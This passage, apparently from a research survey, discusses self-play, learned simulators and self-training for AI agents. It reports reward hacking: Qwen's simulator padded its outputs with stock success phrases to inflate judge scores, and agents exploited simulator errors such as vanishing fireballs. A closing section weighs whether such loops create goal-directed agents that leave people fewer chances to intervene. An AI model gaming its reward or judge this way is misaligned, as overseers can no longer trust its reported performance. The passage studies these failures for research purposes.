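2 [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γR ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in any reward, ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and R is the highest reward for one step. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Suppose that R is 1, γ is 0.99, the rewards are exact and ε_P is 0.01. The penalty is then 396, but the highest possible total reward is 100, so the proof guarantees nothing. Small errors matter this much because they can accumulate over a long task.

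### A larger simulator that takes instructions

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes simulators trained with more than ten million recorded interactions from real environments. The simulators cover seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and Android phones. A judge model compared their predictions with the real responses. The largest simulator scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored only 37.8 on web search, where it has to predict facts that it may not have learned.

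The simulator's training also relied mostly on a judge, and it learned to raise its scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, without becoming more accurate. The Qwen team reduced this by including some exact checks in the reward and specifying in the judge's instructions which parts had to match the real response exactly.

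The simulator helped little in training agents on office and programming tools until the team gave it detailed instructions. On the Tool Decathlon test, the agent's success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after training without the instructions, but rose to 36.1% with them. On the MCPMark test, it rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without them and to 33.8% with them. The instructions described hidden facts, such as a database's contents, and specified when the simulator should produce errors. The team derived them from tasks that strong agents had completed in real environments, so this method still depends on real interaction.

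For web search, the team created 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of invented facts. The database supplied the correct answers, so grading did not depend on the simulator's judgement. An agent trained in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test that uses the real web. An agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps reached 45.6.

A simulator therefore doesn't have to copy reality exactly to be useful. This one deliberately left full answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open the pages. The agent went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4, while the agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5. The advantage may have come more from practicing with these less complete results than from the simulator itself. Training an agent on live search results shortened in the same way would test that explanation.

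A language model can also write the simulator as a program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, recommends this where fixed rules can describe the environment. One system it covers turns a written description of a game into Python code that tree search can use. The code gives consistent results and people can inspect it, but each environment needs its own program. Learned simulators suit less predictable settings but need more data. In the survey's examples, they stopped improving after about 20,000 episodes in small text worlds but were still improving after 160,000 in environments with many tools.

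### What a practice step costs

Self-play SWE-RL tells the proposer to keep each run of the tests under 90 seconds. In that time, AlphaGo Zero could simulate about 360,000 moves, including the network's evaluations. A training run for the software agent used 512 high-end graphics processors, 448 of them to generate attempts.

A learned simulator avoids running the software but has to write out each response. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a response is typically a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the simulator often has to read tens of thousands of tokens first. This takes far more computation than updating a Go board. A simulator can still need less time and computing than a real website. DreamGym cut both to between a fifth and a third for WebArena training. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, however, gives control and variety, not cost, as its reasons for using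 a simulator.

### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

An agent can do well in a learned simulator by exploiting mistakes in its predictions, a problem that doesn't arise in Go, where programs can train on the game's exact rules. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a simulator on 10,000 episodes of random play in a game where monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained an agent entirely inside it. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear. Moving the same way in the real game has neither effect.

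Ha and Schmidhuber could vary how randomly the simulator chose what happened next. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived, up to a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful for the real game, where they did no better than random play, which scored 210. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired. More randomness made the simulator's mistakes harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn.

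A learned simulator can be accurate on average and still mislead training, because training favours whichever strategy scores best. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts a 50% success rate for 99 strategies, but predicts 100% for one that never works. Its average error is one percentage point, yet training in it will favour the strategy that never works.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general version of this. It calls a simulator exploitable if it rates one policy above another that is actually better. When an agent can adjust its policy continuously, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. The proof shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the mistake will do much harm. The paper also shows that serious misrankings cannot occur if the number of steps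 the agent plans ahead stays within a limit that depends on the simulator's accuracy.

Language-model agents can exploit simulated people too. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent practised with a user played by another language model. When that model's replies had little randomness, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher, but its performance with a different model as the user got worse. With more varied replies, its performance did not decline. The fireball game showed the same pattern.

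MuZero regularly tests its learned rules by playing real games, but an agent trained only in a simulator gets no such correction. DreamGym also adds simulated episodes to its store of examples, so one mistaken prediction could influence later ones. Robotics researchers face a similar problem, because a small error in predicting how a gripper touches an object can decide whether it picks the object up. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking that a simulator ranks different versions of a policy in the same order as trials on a real robot. *WoVR* (2026) has its simulator predict shorter stretches and keeps it matched to the robot's policy as the policy changes.

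A system can also use real trials to check the predictions most likely to mislead it. The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose research experiments, using a second model's predictions of their results as the reward. It then runs a few of the top-rated experiments and gives the real results to the second model to improve its later predictions. If the second model overrates some kind of experiment, the system is likely to run experiments of that kind.

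## The dispute over self-play as a general route to superhuman agents

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for single games and smaller gains in language models. Researchers disagree about whether self-play or a similar method could produce an agent that outperforms people at most tasks. Those who think it could have to explain what would replace the rules of a game when an agent works on health, science or business.

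### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose taking rewards from the world itself. Silver was first author on the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, and Sutton proposed the learning rule that TD-Gammon used. They argue that a system trained to imitate people can become competent at many things but can't go beyond what people know. They also argue that a learner soon outgrows artificial data from a fixed procedure, so the data has to improve along with the agent. This happens when the agent learns from the results of its own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

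Silver and Sutton argue that earlier reinforcement learning stayed in simulators because it needed closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. Language-model developers avoided that requirement by having people judge a model's answers. But people who rate a plan before anyone has tried it can't reward merits they fail to see. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on what happens when the plan is carried out. For a cake recipe, that could mean asking people who ate the cake whether it was good, rather than having an expert guess from the recipe. Other signals they suggest include exam results for a language tutor and the measured strength of a new material.

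An agent that pursued one such signal forever would not do what its users ask. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a reward. The user's later satisfaction adjusts the network, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

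This would supply feedback that Language Self-Play lacked, since its judges never saw what happened when someone followed the advice. It would also make practice much slower. AlphaGo Zero got the results of 4.9 million games in three days. If fitness advice takes a month to affect a user's heart rate, an agent with a million users would need about five months to get as many results, and each would also reflect illness, holidays and other events in the user's life. The signals can also mislead, since an agent rewarded for step counts could learn to recommend shaking the phone. Silver and Sutton expect users' complaints to correct faulty rewards over time, though they don't guarantee it, and users can only complain about faults they notice.

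Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The funding shows that investors are confident in Silver, but it isn't evidence that the method works outside games.

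### Schaul's closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a system that gets no information from the world at all. An observer outside it measures how well an agent inside performs, but the measurements never reach the agent, which has to learn from some substitute within the system, such as a reward function. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the agent can still master any desired ability under three conditions:

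- The feedback is informative, and it stays aligned with what the observer wants.
- The agent's experience covers everything the observer cares about.
- The agent has enough capacity and computing power.

In Schaul's example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The agent writes proofs and lemmas, a checker such as Lean tests them, and the agent earns a reward for each new proof of a statement in a fixed collection. It builds up reusable lemmas until it reaches the proof. Schaul notes that mathematics is easier than most cases because a proof checker makes feedback much easier to supply.

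Schaul's paper derives the three conditions as necessary for self-improvement, but its abstract treats them as sufficient. If "enough" feedback, coverage and capacity means whatever amount a given ability requires, they are sufficient almost by definition. The substantive dispute is over whether a closed system can meet them.

Feedback is the hardest requirement to meet. Schaul concedes that no current way of training language models provides feedback good enough for a closed system. Next-word prediction is tied to real text, but it is a poor match for what users want and can't provide feedback beyond the training data. Human preferences match what users want by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A reward model trained on stored preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning uses feedback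 to correct the agent's behaviour, but it can't correct the feedback itself. In R-Zero, for example, the labels got worse as the questions got harder.

KataGo is a good test of coverage because its feedback was correct, yet it still misjudged ring-shaped groups, which rarely came up in its games. Schaul argues more generally that an agent may never try the better behaviour, even if the feedback would always rank it higher.

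Schaul sets capacity aside, arguing that computing power keeps growing and that simple reinforcement learning has repeatedly solved hard problems at large scale. This is reasonable for a claim about what is possible in principle, but it is little help in judging whether self-play is practical for tasks in which one practice step takes a minute of running a program's tests.

Schaul proposes to address weak feedback and narrow coverage by having agents play many "language games", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Each game is a set of rules for an exchange in language, with a score for each player at the end. Nobody knows how to write a single score for everything worth saying, but a debate or a negotiation can have a reliable one. An additional critic would only have to judge which games had been worth playing, and could do so afterwards. *GameSmith* is a small test of this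 idea, and its models learned more from a wider range of games, though mostly by imitating a stronger model.

Even a perfect set of games could not teach an agent some things. Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for thousands of years. They might make great progress in mathematics, but they would never find out the melting point of iron unless one of them already knew it. Silver and Sutton use a similar idea to reach the opposite conclusion. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might explain them by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by running experiments. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

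### Where the improvement comes from

Sceptics make the same point about language models that train on their own output. AlphaZero improves through search. The rules of Go already determine the value of every position, so with more computing time the program can estimate those values more accurately. MuZero searches with rules it has learned, but corrects them using real games. A language model that trains on its own best answers has neither fixed rules nor real games to correct it. It learns to give immediately an answer it could already have reached by thinking longer. On this view the gains run out after two or three rounds, partly because a model trained to produce only its better answers no longer produces worse ones to compare them with.

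The objection is strongest for facts, but a model can learn a good deal without new ones. A proposer can multiply 53 by 61 and ask the solver to factor 3,233, knowing the answer without being able to factor. A model can also insert a mistake in a chosen step of a sound argument, then practise finding and repairing it. When making or checking a problem is easier than solving it, a model can use computing time to produce correct labels that it could not have produced by answering directly. Such practice has a limit, but nobody has shown that the limit is low. In Lean, models trained by self-play kept solving new problems for many more than three rounds before progress levelled off.

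Sutton has a different objection, which also applies to simulators. In 2026 he and Khurram Javed, a former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent knows about it is an approximation that needs constant updating.

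This is a strong argument against Schaul's closed system and against training an agent entirely in a learned copy of a website, which will go out of date when the site changes. It doesn't apply to Go, where the simulator is exact. An agent can also learn a skill in a simulator that doesn't match the world. By practicing in Qwen's invented worlds, an agent learned to open more pages when it searched, a habit that remains useful when the facts change.

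### An automatic curriculum

Slides for *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, question whether proposer-solver training is self-play at all. It isn't a zero-sum game and has no equilibrium to approach, so the slides call it "more like autonomous curriculum learning". In chess, each improvement is a step toward play that no opponent can beat. A curriculum has no such destination, and it can keep getting harder without teaching anything new, as with ever longer multiplication. (SPIRAL's text games are an exception, since they have two opposed players.)

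The paper therefore proposes to measure what a round of training data has to teach. The measure, epiplexity, comes from earlier work on what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It starts by choosing, from all the models P within given limits on size and computation, the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the model. Epiplexity is the length |P| of the best model, which measures how much structure the learner has to absorb. The second term measures what still looks random to the learner.

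Nobody can search all possible models, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data. For each token, they take the number of bits the model needed before it had seen that token and subtract the number the fully trained model needs. The estimate is the sum of these differences over all tokens. The probabilities below are invented and assume that the model doesn't memorize the coin flips.

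| Token | Probability before learning | Probability after training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues a pattern the model already knows | 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 bits |
| Records a coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| Follows a rule the model has yet to learn | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 − 1 = 2 bits |

Trivial data and pure noise both score zero, whereas a measure of difficulty alone would give noise the highest possible score.

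*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* applies this to the three kinds of problem in Absolute Zero. Solvers could learn much more from problems that asked for a program than from those that asked for an input or an output. The amount a solver could learn increased with its size up to a point and then decreased, which the researchers attribute to memorization. Over successive rounds of self-play, the estimate of how much the solver could learn fluctuated instead of rising. The researchers recommend feeding the solver's improvements back into the proposer and checker, increasing the model's size or thinking time as training goes on, and having the proposer look for outside material where the solver fails.

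They present these experiments as small and diagnostic, and none tests the three recommendations. They also warn that few others have validated epiplexity, and that data can contain a lot of structure that doesn't help with the task. The measure can show that a loop has stopped producing anything new to learn, but a high value doesn't show that the model is getting better at anything people want.

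In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero self-training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 15 rounds, much longer than in the original experiments. They tested the model on 500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Accuracy of a single attempt | Solved in at least one of eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
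| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the end, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had once solved within eight attempts, so training was no longer just making it more reliable at what it could already do. Wang and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six self-training methods they ran, including Absolute Zero, which gets its answers from a code interpreter. The decline therefore can't be due only to a lack of externally checked answers. Lin also found that scores can collapse even when a code grader checks every answer.

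Wang and colleagues also use the name "learnable information gain", but for a simpler measure than epiplexity. They train a small model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. If the new round repeats the old one, the gain is zero. In all six runs, the gain fell below a set threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop. Unlike epiplexity, it would also be high for a round of gibberish, so it detects only repetition. Adding outside problems after the stopping point raised their own method's average score on seven mathematics tests from 53.6 to 55.7. This supports the sceptics' view that a stalled loop needs outside input, though two points is a modest improvement.

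### AlphaGo Zero as amplification

If some version of the route works, the kind of agent it produces matters. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes AlphaGo Zero's training in terms that could apply to any task. A slow procedure that calls a weak policy many times gives better answers than the policy does alone. The policy is then trained to give those better answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved policy. In Go, the weak policy is the network and the slow procedure is tree search.

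Outside Go, the procedure might break a question into parts. A model that can't directly say how many seconds are in a leap year may still know that the year has 366 days, that a day has 86,400 seconds, and how to multiply them to get 31,622,400. Training on many such answers would teach the model to handle these questions in one step, and it could then use that ability to answer parts of harder questions.

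Christiano saw this as a promising way to build safe systems. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and nobody knows how to write one. Amplification only needs a way to make a policy more capable without changing its aims. Christiano thought that letting a well-meaning model think longer might qualify, but ruled out using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world. A commenter, Ofer, explained that such a search maximizes whatever score it has, and that maximizing a slightly wrong score hard enough is dangerous. Ofer also considered the training step the hardest to make safe, because a network can copy good answers without acquiring the aims behind them.

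### Whether the loop can create a goal

The same description raises the worry that self-play might turn a language model with weak and inconsistent aims into an agent that pursues some aim relentlessly. A system is goal-directed to the extent that it picks actions for their effect on some outcome, and keeps steering toward that outcome when circumstances change. The worry is based on what self-play did to AlphaGo Zero's network, which began with random weights and no tendency to win. By the end of training, the network chose strong moves without any search, though it had been given no examples of good moves. It was still some 2,130 Elo points weaker than the full program.

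People supplied AlphaGo Zero's goal, however, along with the rules and the search. The rules defined a win, and from the first training game the search favoured moves that led to one. The network started out weak and with no aim of its own, and training taught it to favour those moves too. AlphaGo Zero is therefore not an example of a weak goal growing into a strong one.

The result was also narrow. DeepMind (2021) points out that AlphaZero trained separately on each game and had to start again to learn another. Its actions were moves on a board, and its training did not reward it for affecting anything else.

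The reply about human design is less reassuring than it sounds, because developers of language-model agents also supply a goal, an environment and a way of finding better actions. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system given these can learn to pursue its goal far better than its designers could. AlphaGo Zero's narrowness is no safeguard for other systems either, because Silver and Sutton want to build broader agents that act in the real world for months or years toward distant goals. They acknowledge that this leaves people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents which stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret.

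It is less clear what happens to aims that nobody supplied. In the discussion below *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner observed that a game of Go eventually has a winner even if both players move at random, and that this keeps the network's training grounded in reality. A model that learns only from longer versions of its own thinking has no such result to learn from. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable. R-Zero trains a model on the majority vote among its own answers, which strengthens whatever answer it already tends to give, right or wrong. A tendency to give a certain answer is very different from a goal, and no experiment described here has shown self-training turning a weak aim into a strong one. But a loop without an outside result does amplify existing tendencies, whether or not its designers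 wanted them.

Learning from the real world would again test agents against an outside result, and it would also slow their self-improvement. Silver and Sutton note that trials of a new drug cannot be completed overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit the pace of self-improvement. The delays would be shortest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result in seconds or minutes.
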